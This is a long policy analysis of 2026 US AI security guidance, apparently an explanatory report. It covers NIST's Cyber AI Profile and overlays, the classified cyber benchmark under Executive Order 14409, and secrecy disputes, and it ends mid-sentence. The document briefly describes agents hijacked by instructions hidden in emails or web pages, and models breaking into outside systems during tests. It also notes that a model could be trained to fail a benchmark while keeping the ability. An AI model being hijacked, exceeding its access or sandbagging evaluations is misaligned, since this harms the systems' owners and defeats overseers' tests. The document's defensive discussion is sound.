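Almost all organisations have to protect their computers from attackers who may be using frontier AI models, and many also run AI systems that need protection. NIST has been working on public guidance for these organisations since February 2025. It planned a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and a series of control overlays with more detailed security measures. As of early December 2026, it had not published what it calls an initial public draft of either. This work is separate from the classified test under Executive Order 14409, which applies to the models themselves.

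### The framework and its profiles

The current version of the framework, CSF 2.0, describes the results an organisation should achieve and leaves the methods to each organisation. It has six functions, which are divided into categories and then into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome that a well-run organisation should achieve, such as stating clearly how much risk it will accept.

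Because the outcomes are general, a bank and a water company can use the same framework, but neither gets much help in deciding what to do first. A community profile is a version of the framework for one industry or technology. It covers what is different about the outcomes in that setting, and many profiles also indicate which outcomes matter most. NIST already has profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services, and is writing one for semiconductor manufacturing.

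The Cyber AI Profile does the same for AI. Security chiefs had told NIST that daily operations took up all their time and that they would find help with priorities useful, according to slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). Security specialists also wanted NIST to build on existing practices instead of inventing new ones. NIST issued a concept paper in February 2025 and held a workshop in April and three working sessions in August and September. It released a preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, on 16 December. By then, the project's community of interest had more than 6,500 contributors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

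### Secure, Defend and Thwart

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides AI cybersecurity into three focus areas called Secure, Defend and Thwart.

Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems (including models, agents, prompts and data) and their suppliers. AI tends to be less predictable than other software, and its faults are harder to find and diagnose. Some weaknesses are also hard to fix because they are part of the model or its training data.

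Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own defences. A model can pick out the serious alerts from among thousands and suggest a response. Some security teams are experimenting with groups of agents that look for attacks, respond to them and check one another's work.

Thwart covers preparation for attackers who use AI. Their attacks can be faster, larger and easier to launch, and can adapt as they go. Megas and colleagues give examples such as faked audio or video messages tailored to the victim, malicious software that evades virus scanners, and agents that carry out successive stages of an attack. The advice is for organisations that face these attacks. A developer that wants to stop criminals from using its model would get more help from NIST AI 800-1, the unfinished guidelines on misuse. The profile does not cover CBRN weapons.

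The areas overlap. An AI tool that sorts alerts belongs under Defend, but it also needs the protections under Secure because someone might attack it. The draft deliberately does not define AI, and its examples range from search engines to agents. This should help the text stay current, but some of the advice has to be general enough to apply to both a spam filter and an agent that can spend money.

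Megas and colleagues give every outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each focus area, making 318 ratings in all. Organisations should usually address outcomes rated 1 first and those rated 2 next. A 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress is not the same as low priority. They call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to adapt them to their own circumstances. Each rating is accompanied by points to consider and references to other guidance. The Defend column also suggests ways AI could help to achieve some of the outcomes.

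### One outcome in all three areas

Outcome GV.OC-05 is that "outcomes, capabilities, and services that the organization depends on are understood and communicated". The table summarises the draft's advice on this outcome and how a hypothetical electricity company might apply it. The company uses one AI system to balance the load on its grid and another to sort security alerts.

| Focus area | Priority | Advice in the draft | What the company might do |
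|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Identify business outcomes that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams. Users need to know how the AI makes decisions, how to spot its mistakes and what to do about them. | Record that load balancing depends on AI, and train control-room staff to recognise an implausible forecast and take over by hand |
| Defend | 2 | Identify defences that rely on AI. Guard against manipulation, declining accuracy and invented output with human checks and confidence thresholds. | Let the alert tool disconnect a computer by itself only when it is very confident, and send other cases to an analyst |
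| Thwart | 3 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." | Keep its existing list of critical services up to date |

A general note for this outcome adds that AI output is unpredictable, so organisations need guardrails and backup plans.

The ratings make sense for this company. A bad forecast could cut off customers, so staff who rely on the load-balancing system need to understand its limits. For Thwart, the company needs to know which services it depends on, but that list is the same whether or not an attacker uses AI.

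The order is different for GV.RM-02, which covers how much risk an organisation will accept. Megas and colleagues rate it 2 for Secure and Defend but 1 for Thwart, because new AI-enabled attacks may require organisations to reconsider their risk tolerance. The electricity company might once have decided that nobody would bother to write an attack for its obscure old control software, but it needs to revisit that decision if AI makes such attacks easy to write.

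The example also shows that the draft leaves much for companies to decide. Under Defend, a company should set a confidence threshold, but it chooses the number. An auditor could check that a threshold exists, but would have no standard for judging whether 80% or 99% was right.

### Changes after the comments

NIST received more than 1,400 comments. Many commenters found the ratings unclear, and some could not tell what to do when the same outcome had different ratings in different areas. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session on 28 April, said that the agency now preferred to drop the ratings.

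It reasoned that a hospital and a shop may need different priorities, and that an organisation using two profiles could get conflicting ratings. Ratings could also make the document go out of date, because today's urgent task may soon be routine. And a security manager who asked for money for an outcome rated 3 might find the rating used against the request.

These are good reasons, but NIST would be removing something that security chiefs had said would help them. Large companies can set their own priorities, so the loss would be greater for smaller organisations, which workshop participants had singled out as needing practical help, according to NIST. As a compromise, NIST could keep a short list of urgent outcomes for organisations with little expertise and leave the rest unrated.

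Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST had used where AI makes no real difference. Encrypting a model's weights, for example, is much like encrypting any other stored data. But some commenters thought the phrase could hide problems that ordinary measures do not fully cover, such as malicious prompts and theft of the model. NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is a smaller change than it looks, because the new phrase would still officially mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient.

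Another open question was who should be responsible for each outcome. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 12 May proposed naming the relevant roles (developers, deployers, managers and end users) alongside each one. The electricity company could then show an auditor that somebody was responsible for every task. NIST recognised that this might add complexity and make the profile seem rigid, because organisations divide work differently.

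Commenters disagreed about whether the profile should mention an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into an AI system. Supporters wanted one so that buyers could trace a model's origins. Opponents thought the standards and software for producing such lists were too immature. NIST preferred to include a minimum list and suggested 14 possible items, including the model's version, its training data and a digital signature to show that nobody has altered it. But it acknowledged that this work might distract from the profile itself.

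### Control overlays

The profile describes outcomes, so an organisation still has to choose specific measures. Many use the catalogue of controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Each control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can use a system or logging what it does. A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls.

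A control overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system. According to NIST, developing an overlay can involve selecting controls, changing them, adding explanations and filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, if a control lets an organisation choose how often to review its logs, an overlay for AI agents could require a daily review, or an immediate alert when an agent tries to use a forbidden tool. Overlays are voluntary, and organisations can use all or part of one.

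NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI:

- assistants based on large language models
- predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts demand
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the development of AI systems.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says the overlays will draw on existing documents, including the draft of NIST AI 800-1. Some of that draft's advice, such as how to protect a model's weights from theft, could therefore appear in an official security document even though NIST never finished the draft.

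NIST has made little progress on the overlays. It published a concept paper on all five in August 2025 and hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. As of 2 December 2026, the project's web page listed nothing later.

In the outline, NIST (2026) assumed that an organisation already had the "moderate" baseline of controls in place, and asked readers to suggest alternatives. The assumption keeps the overlay short, because it only has to cover what AI changes. But a small firm without the baseline would need to do a lot of ordinary security work before the overlay was much use.

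Starting with predictive AI was probably the easiest choice, because many such systems are well understood and only produce a forecast or a label. Guidance for models that can take actions was more urgent, since the break-ins that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved such models.

### Security standards for agents

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can send messages, run programs or change files. Attackers can also hijack it with instructions hidden in an email or web page.

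CAISI has studied these attacks on real products and found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. It also reported security flaws to three leading American AI companies, after building complete attacks to see how hard the flaws would be to exploit. The companies fixed all the reported flaws, according to the workshop slides. OpenAI credited CAISI with finding flaws that could have let an attacker compromise ChatGPT's agent mode.

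On 8 January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information on the security of AI agents, with replies due by 9 March. It wanted to know which threats are unique to agents, how developers and users can make agents safer, where existing cybersecurity methods fall short, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor what a deployed agent can access. The replies could inform later voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own tests.

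NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, before the replies were due. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which runs the Cyber AI Profile project, was considering a project on agents' identities. If an agent requests a payment from a bank, the bank needs to know which agent sent the request, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do.

The profile drew similar requests from participants in the January workshop, who wanted more examples involving agents. In May, participants in a working session discussed how to cover them. They also discussed "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request, even from a user or program already inside it. This suits agents well because an attacker may have hijacked an agent that was trustworthy earlier.

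By early December, NIST had drafted a common vocabulary for attacks on AI agents but apparently no detailed standard for securing them. NIST says it intends its November taxonomy of attacks to inform later standards and practice guides. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued joint voluntary guidance on handling incidents involving AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

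### The missed timetable

NIST gave its clearest public timetable in May 2026, when Victoria Pillitteri, who manages security engineering and risk management there, told a conference that she expected the profile "sometime this summer" if the agency approved it. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* also gives her dates for the overlays. She said the administration's priority was speed, and that NIST would issue the drafts one after another to publish something quickly and learn from each.

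| Document | Expected in May 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft of the Cyber AI Profile | Summer 2026 | Not published; NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November |
| Draft overlay for predictive AI | Summer 2026 | Only the January outline |
| Draft overlay for AI agents | Late summer to early autumn 2026 | Only the 2025 concept paper |
| Final guidance | By 2027 | No date announced |

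The final profile could be a long way off. NIST's *DRAFT Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) has no dates and includes another public workshop, and possibly a second public draft, before the final version.

NIST published related documents in the meantime. In August it released a preliminary guide to using AI for the analysis and reporting that go with the Cybersecurity Framework (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). The same month it issued summaries of its two Cyber AI Profile workshops. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers a meeting held 16 months earlier. In November NIST reported on its May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and may write new material for model developers.

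NIST does not appear to have explained the delay. One likely cause is the number of comments, especially as the agency was reconsidering the ratings, roles and format at once. Another may be that the proposed roles come from NIST's general AI risk framework, which it was also revising under the White House's AI action plan. Pillitteri's remark about approval could mean that a finished draft was waiting for permission, but there is no public evidence of this.

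NIST had already missed its summer target when President Trump ordered the use of the term "super intelligence" on 29 September, but the order did create extra work. NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile* on its web page, while the December 2025 draft keeps its old title because NIST did not alter earlier documents. The overlays were renamed on 20 October. The new abbreviation is awkward for them because SP 800-53 already uses "SI" for its system and information integrity controls, so a control labelled SI-1 has no special connection with AI.

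The wait is not unusual for NIST, which took from February 2025 to December 2026 to produce a second public draft of its semiconductor profile (NIST, 2026). NIST also dropped the "criticality tables" from that draft, much as it proposes to drop the ratings for AI.

### Whether slow guidance is still useful

Critics are largely right that voluntary drafts trail the technology. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks AI could complete would have grown more than fivefold in the year after NIST released the preliminary profile. SiliconANGLE reported that some security professionals thought the draft fell short even when it was new. Pillitteri herself said NIST's standards could not keep pace with AI.

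She defended the guidance as a basic playbook for improving the security organisations already have. "It's not a rip and replace," she said. Many commenters wanted the same thing. Workshop participants asked NIST not to be too specific, so that the profile would stay useful as AI changed. Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, supported the profile. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs both groups, stressed that the profile builds on a framework that is already widely adopted.

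This is a good argument for the profile. A company should know which of its services depend on AI, whichever model it uses, and it is more likely to act on that advice if it fits its existing security programme. But support for a voluntary draft is weak evidence that people will use it, because supporting it commits them to nothing. The wide use of the underlying framework is better evidence.

The argument is weaker for the overlays, especially those for agents. Overlays are meant to give specific instructions, and instructions written for the agents of early 2026 may not suit those of 2027. NIST could reasonably take its time over the profile while issuing short overlays that it revises every few months. Pillitteri's plan to publish drafts in sequence was a step in that direction, but no draft has come out of it yet.

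Consensus doesn't have to take this long, either. ETSI turned the British code into a European standard in eleven months, though that standard covers only the security of AI systems, which is roughly what the Secure part of NIST's profile covers. NIST could have published that part first and left Defend and Thwart for later.

The delay in publishing the profile matters more to ordinary organisations, and to agencies that want to build on NIST's work, than to leading AI developers. If the Pentagon writes the AI security framework that Congress ordered before NIST's next draft appears, it will have only the preliminary draft to draw on, including ratings that NIST no longer wants. Faster publication would not have prevented the most serious incidents of 2026, because they took place at leading AI developers, which have far more expertise than the profile's typical reader.

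## The classified US test for cyber capability, June to November 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The order is for companies that build the most capable models, whereas NIST's guidance is for organisations that have to defend themselves. A developer whose model reaches a classified threshold can let the government examine it before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews in the summer, but the White House has refused to publish it.

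### The draft shelved in May

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this announcement began the process that led to the order. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) also links the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Human experts can do the same work, but they are few and cannot search thousands of programs at once.

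The White House planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

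Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but both the May draft and the final order ruled out compulsory approval. The main change Lennett identifies is that the government's time to examine a model before its release to trusted partners fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Developers had a commercial reason to want a shorter period. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and a 90-day wait would have used up much of that lead.

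### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. They had to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

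- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. A developer that ignores the framework therefore does not violate the order.

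The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. A company could therefore give the government 30 days, spend three more months with trusted partners and still be within the order's terms.

The order is less clear about who decides. It requires agencies to determine the threshold, and adds that the NSA director shall make "such a determination". Read literally, this means the director chooses the threshold. The think tank IAPS instead reads it to mean the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both. This is the most practical reading, because someone has to apply the threshold to each model and the order names nobody else.

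The work involves six bodies.

| Body | Role under section 3 |
|---|---|
| NSA, for the Pentagon | Jointly builds the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination |
| Treasury | Jointly builds the benchmark and framework |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Jointly builds the benchmark and framework; advises NSA's director on the determination |
| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Advises on the design and on the determination |
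| The president's science adviser | Advises on the design and on the determination |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Advises on the design; has no named role in the determination |

NSA was a natural choice because Biden's memorandum had already given it the classified cyber tests. The same memorandum had made NIST the hub for test results and contact with developers, but here NIST has only an advisory role. Trump provided no new money for the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the benchmark would need and which organisations should do the technical work.

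The order sets no test for CBRN weapons. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its voluntary agreements, but the order assigns nobody to decide whether the biological risk justifies an early review.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate work when several companies use AI to scan the same program, confirm which flaws are real, and help get the most urgent ones fixed first. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

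Companies are more willing to share information about flaws if the law protects them from being sued for doing so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides such protection, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A court filing by the American advocacy group Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), quotes an official as saying that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

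By September, GOLD EAGLE was relying on VINCE, a platform for reporting flaws, instead of the broader system the White House had described in July. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports doubts about whether the Treasury had the authority to coordinate the work and whether the team handling the reports could cope with the volume AI would produce. A single store of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for attackers.

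### One model's path to release

Suppose a mid-sized American company has nearly finished training a closed model that is good at finding software flaws. It wants to release it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public some weeks later.

The company first has to decide whether to contact the government. It can run public hacking benchmarks, but it cannot compare the results with a classified threshold. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not define that phrase or specify how early in development a company should contact the government. Testing halfway through training may miss abilities the model gains later, and testing a week before release leaves no time for the review.

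If the company asks, the agencies run their benchmark. The public text does not specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, or whether the company must switch off its safeguards. These choices can determine whether a model scores above or below a threshold. The NSA director then decides whether the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for this decision, provides no right to an explanation or appeal, and does not state whether a later version of the model needs a new decision.

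If the model is covered, the company can give the government access from 30 January, 30 days before the planned release to partners. The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but leaves those terms to the framework. It does not specify whether the government receives a copy of the weights or uses the model on the company's machines. A government copy would be another target for theft, and the Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

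If the agencies found on the twentieth day that the model could break into the control systems of a common type of water plant, the order would not specify what either side should do next. Section 3 gives the government no power to require a fix or extend the review, so the company could go ahead on 1 March. The company might well agree to wait, but the public text has no procedure for settling a disagreement over how long.

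The company and the government also have to choose the trusted partners. Elsewhere in the order, Trump asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This suggests who might qualify, but there are no criteria and no rule for who makes the final decision. A water company that runs the vulnerable control system would have a strong case for early access, but it might not be able to keep the model secure.

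The last step is public release. The order sets no deadline for ending the trusted-partner stage and describes no monitoring after release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the unpublished framework fills some of these gaps, with secure storage for models and detailed logs of who has access to them. Several officials from across the administration would carry out the review, instead of a single office. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

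### Two models withdrawn in June

The administration began to control access to models and information about them before the agencies had finished their work under section 3. It told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The article appeared on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order.

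In July, NIST published CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the halt was not complete. It may apply mainly to American models, for which the public already relied mostly on Britain's evaluations.

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly available version of Mythos 5 and the directive as a ban on its use by foreigners. The directive led to the suspension of both models worldwide. Anthropic probably could not have separated its foreign users from its American ones in that time.

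According to Protect Democracy, the bureau had never used this authority to control access to a model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. These accounts don't prove that the government was wrong about the danger, but they suggest that Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger the controls.

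On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that such government vetting should not become permanent, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The bureau lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

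The government therefore took its strongest known action over a model's cyber capability seven weeks before the deadline for the test meant to measure such capability. This timing weakens any claim that the June restrictions show how the new system works. A finished benchmark might have helped Anthropic by giving it a result to cite.

### The framework and who has seen it

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The announcement did not make clear whether the classified benchmark was also ready, and Faegre Drinker reported that the benchmark appeared to have missed its deadline.

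The following day White House staff presented the framework to selected companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even companies that plan to follow it may be relying on memory. According to Semafor, officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, although they did not intend to release the text.

According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but it does not clearly define either the capabilities or the danger. That description is broader than the cyber capability in the order and could include help with a biological weapon. Outsiders cannot tell without the text whether the drafters intended the broader scope or the sources were summarising loosely.

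The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If a Chinese open-weight model reaches the classified threshold, attackers can download it without US government review, so trusted partners have only the months before its release to fix their systems. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

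Smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly absent from the briefings. Stan's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest developers. Allied governments also had little information. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models.

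### The lawsuit over seven pages

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, OSTP, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also asked for records on GOLD EAGLE, the companies taking part in both programmes and the legal authority for them.

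The group sued on 1 September because no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up the request. It wanted the documents by the end of the month, before Congress had to decide on the information-sharing law. Later in September the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

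Protect Democracy posted the refusal letter with its Vaughn index, a list that describes withheld records without revealing their contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; privileged internal advice |
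| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

In the letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and said it could not release even part of any record. That claim is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The exemption applies to classified records, and under the order only the benchmarking process is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been careless.

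At seven pages, the document probably does not contain the test itself. It more likely describes how a company applies, what access it gives and how it protects the model. Some of these details, such as where the government keeps a model during the review, could help a thief. A deadline or a right of appeal, if the framework contains either, seems less likely to do so.

The first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before the limited releases of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. Officials were therefore approving partners for early access to what the index calls a "covered model" before they had finished the rules for doing so, and they were still approving partners in mid-September.

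The government cited only the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, when it published its summary.

### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. Developers could train on public tasks, a common problem with benchmarks, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. Publishing the tasks could also help attackers. If NSA tests models on a particular kind of industrial controller, an attacker might conclude that the controller is important and vulnerable.

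The reason for keeping the threshold secret is less obvious. As with nuclear tests, publishing it would reveal little by itself, but it might let a developer that could estimate its score from earlier results stop just short of the threshold.

The argument for hiding the procedure is weaker still. According to The Daily Signal, the reasons given for secrecy were national security and that the framework would change as technology developed. But NIST publishes drafts because they will change. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." His position is the most persuasive in the dispute, because classifying only the benchmark would keep most of the security benefit while letting companies know what to expect.

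Trusted partners are a more difficult case because organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model are attractive targets, and a full public list could put them at risk. The government also argues that the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. Neither point justifies withholding the criteria for choosing partners. A small electricity company that knew the criteria could work towards meeting them, and a rejected applicant could see whether officials had applied them fairly.

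Secrecy also hurts the quality of the test. Benchmarks often contain mistakes. Outsiders know about the wrong file name in the international network's hacking test because the testers published their analysis. A similar mistake in NSA's benchmark could make a dangerous model look safe. NSA's specialists might find it, but they would have fewer people to help them and less pressure to admit it.

OpenAI or Anthropic can ask officials what they expect, but a smaller developer outside the briefings cannot budget for a secure testing environment or plan a launch date around a review whose rules it has never seen. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that such companies might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. If they did not, they would remain the developers the government knows least about.

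Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts the arrangement with the approval of medicines and vehicles, where regulators use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or experts can later examine. The comparison is fair for the procedure but less so for the test, because a hacking test may become useless if the developer knows how it works, while a drug trial does not.

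The order has one clear advantage over Biden's, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues. A benchmark can measure hacking ability directly, so it could catch a small, efficient model that Biden's computing threshold would have missed. The disadvantage is that any company could check itself against Biden's threshold, whereas only a small group can do this with the NSA's.

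### Separating the standard-setter from the tester

The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If NSA sets the threshold too high or runs the test badly, nobody else with the necessary expertise is in a position to notice the error. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they also help design the system.

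The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with the right clearances would still make the final decision.

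NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so a power grid operator could qualify because of the service it protects, even if it is not well known in Washington.

An extra assessor takes time and money. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts. But the delay could be a problem if the assessment has to fit into the same 30 days as the rest of the review. A centre that needs two weeks to repeat the tests would use nearly half that period. The government could avoid this by having the centre check the benchmark in advance and repeat only borderline results.

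The centres would also be less independent of NSA than of developers. NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which sponsors several of the centres and would appoint them as assessors. They could catch technical mistakes but might be slower to challenge a decision that their sponsor wanted. Publishing the criteria, the cheaper of the two reforms, would help because people outside the government could then spot odd choices and object to them.

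### Whether the framework is a licence

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the argument at greater length for the Center for American Progress, where he is vice president for technology policy. He argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though none does on its own. The government withdrew Anthropic's models, OpenAI then limited its own release at the government's request, and the administration later approved a wider launch. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

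People with quite different politics agree, so the criticism is unlikely to be only partisan, although they were all reacting to the same few weeks of events. Cato described "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that events had confirmed an earlier warning about involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

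The government says the framework is voluntary and balances American leadership in AI with concerns about cybersecurity, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The disclaimer in section 3 supports this position, as does the fact that export controls come from separate laws, which the Commerce Department could have used without any order on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did too little because it was voluntary.

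Conner's description fits the events of June better than the finished framework. For a few weeks, the Commerce Department decided who could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before a broad launch. But no company is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, or to have released a covered model against the government's wishes. Such a case would be the best test of whether the system is voluntary. Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. A source told Axios the framework relies on their wish to be in the government's "good graces".

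If the system does work as a licence, it gives developers fewer protections than a formal licensing system, which usually lets applicants read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and challenge a refusal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to grant that power openly, for limited periods and with court review.

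## The White House task force and the bills in Congress, September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside systems several times during tests. The White House responded in the autumn with a voluntary accord and a task force that has no legal powers of its own. Other proposals would give the government power to test models or stop their release, but none had become law by early December.

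### The change of name

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new term applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to old rules, contracts or grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST's testing centre, CAISI, became CAISSI that autumn.

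The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, so it does not change which systems a standard covers, though a new definition from Congress could. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in current law. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A law using that definition might leave out models that can already help with a cyberattack.

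### The accord

The same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

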